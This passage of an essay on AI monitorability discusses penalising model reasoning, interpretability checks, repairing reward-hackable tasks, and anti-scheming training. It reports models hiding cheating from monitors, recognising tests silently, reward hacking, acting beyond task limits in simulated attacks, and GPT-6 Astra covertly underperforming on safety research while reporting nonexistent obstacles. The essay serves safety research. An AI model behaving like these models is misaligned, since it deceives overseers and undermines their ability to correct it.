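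Anthropic's similar accident with Claude Mythos Preview was at least its second, according to Redwood Research. Redwood criticises the company's processes because human oversight will decrease as AI systems do more of the development work, and the same mistake would matter more with a more powerful model.

Both disclosures make it hard to take a policy as proof of what happened in training. OpenAI's accidents affected several released models before the company found them. Outside review helps somewhat. OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. The reviewer wants such reviews to become routine, so that outsiders can judge whether a company has enough evidence for its claims about risk.

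In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company now assesses significant new training methods for their effect on monitorability before adopting them. This assessment could catch a method that makes reasoning less informative even if the method never grades the reasoning, provided the assessment measures the kind of reasoning that changes.

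### Training against the monitor and checking another way

A strict ban on penalising reasoning also prevents real improvements. In the invented example, the penalty raised the number of honest models from 20 to 35. A developer who could identify those 35 would be better off with the penalty. The lie-detector experiments suggest that such gains are possible in practice, since accurate detection and limited drift made some models more honest, in one case on a benchmark that the detector did not help score.

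The separate check has to be good, however. After the penalty, the example has 35 honest models and 65 silent cheats. If a second test clears every honest model and catches a share s of the silent cheats, the chance that a cleared model is honest is

35 / (35 + 65 × (1 − s)).

To get back to 80%, the second test has to catch about 87% of the silent cheats. A test that catches half of them gives only about 52%.

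A developer with a test that good could train on it and leave the reasoning alone. However, a careful investigation may be practical for each model but not for each of millions of training attempts. A test used in training can also develop the same blind spots as the monitor it was meant to check. For programming tasks, where hidden tests are easy to run and hard to fool, I expect little benefit from penalising the reasoning as well.

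Tools that read a model's internal activity are another candidate for the separate check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built from two language models. The first turns a list of numbers representing the target model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about what was happening inside the target.

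Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without writing that the situation might be a test, but the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool found signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning hardly mentioned it in most of them.

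The descriptions can still be wrong. Training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers, not true statements, so a description could contain a false detail and still help recover the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. Because both halves of the tool start as copies of the target model, a target trained to leave something out of its reasoning might produce a tool that leaves it out too, which would be worth testing.

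According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic wants such tools soon because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a developer can use their output as a reason to investigate a model that seems safe, but not as the only grounds for penalising its reasoning.

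### Repairing the task or teaching the reasoning

A penalty leaves the original reward for cheating in place. Developers can remove that reward by repairing the task, for example by fixing a scorer that accepts wrong answers or dropping a problem that has no honest solution.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when developers leave such tasks in. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model, called Hacker Opus, cheated readily. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things if the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

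This supports repairing tasks, because the flawed ones taught the model to cheat. It also suggests that the harm may be hard to notice in ordinary use. Mathur reports that Anthropic is now improving its reinforcement learning tasks. The flaws are hard to find, and a model that openly writes about exploiting them helps greatly. Developers who plan to repair their tasks therefore have a particular reason not to base rewards on the model's reasoning.

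Sometimes developers need to fix a model's instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would attack outside targets during simulated cybersecurity work. Financial Express reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, often after its reasoning showed that it recognised the limits of its task. The rate fell substantially when the testers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

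A more ambitious approach is to teach models the reasoning developers want. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced a way to teach a model written safety rules and train it to recall and reason about them before answering. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this method against scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the results.

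The rules forbade strategic deception and covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They also required the model to refuse and alert people if it couldn't comply. After training, the models quoted these rules in their reasoning and applied them to new tasks. The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately from the training environments. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though some serious failures remained.

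The improvement was smaller in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently here, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The company doesn't fully understand why deception didn't fall further.

One possible reason is that the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. Ordinary training for ability also made models more aware of tests, so this side effect isn't unique to the anti-scheming method.

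Test recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test. Since recognition makes covert actions rarer, o3 must have acted covertly at least 13% of the time when it didn't recognise one. It would then have needed to recognise about 97% of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%. That is a high share, but it is difficult to check from the reasoning alone, because Anthropic found that Claude can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

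The anti-scheming training therefore teaches the wanted reasoning but does not repair a task. OpenAI judged the models' goals by reading their reasoning, which it says works only without optimisation pressure on that reasoning, but the method trains a model to reason in a particular way. A model that has learned to cite a rule against deception will probably cite it whether or not the rule determines its actions, so the citation is weaker evidence than the fall in covert actions.

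### When hiding has another cause

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

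To test the effect, OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives the gap after OpenAI excluded successive groups of attempts:

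| Attempts included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts where Astra's reasoning contained some ethical doubt but no decision to hold back. A developer who penalised such doubts might have removed the best clue to the poor work without improving the work itself.

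OpenAI hasn't established that this is another case of a penalty teaching a model to hide misbehaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one grader rated covert withholding higher than open refusal or complete work, which could have encouraged it, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that this grader was the cause. OpenAI also examined a dataset used in another stage of training. Subtracting the dataset's effect from the model's weights closed the gap, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone was responsible.

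OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is that Astra was too cautious. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by 50%, and the company found no evidence that it was strategically obstructing safety research. So a model can do worse work without disclosing it even if nobody has penalised its reasoning. Concealment alone is therefore poor evidence of how a developer trained a model.

Outsiders may soon be able to examine the training more directly. Under an agreement from November 2026, six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.
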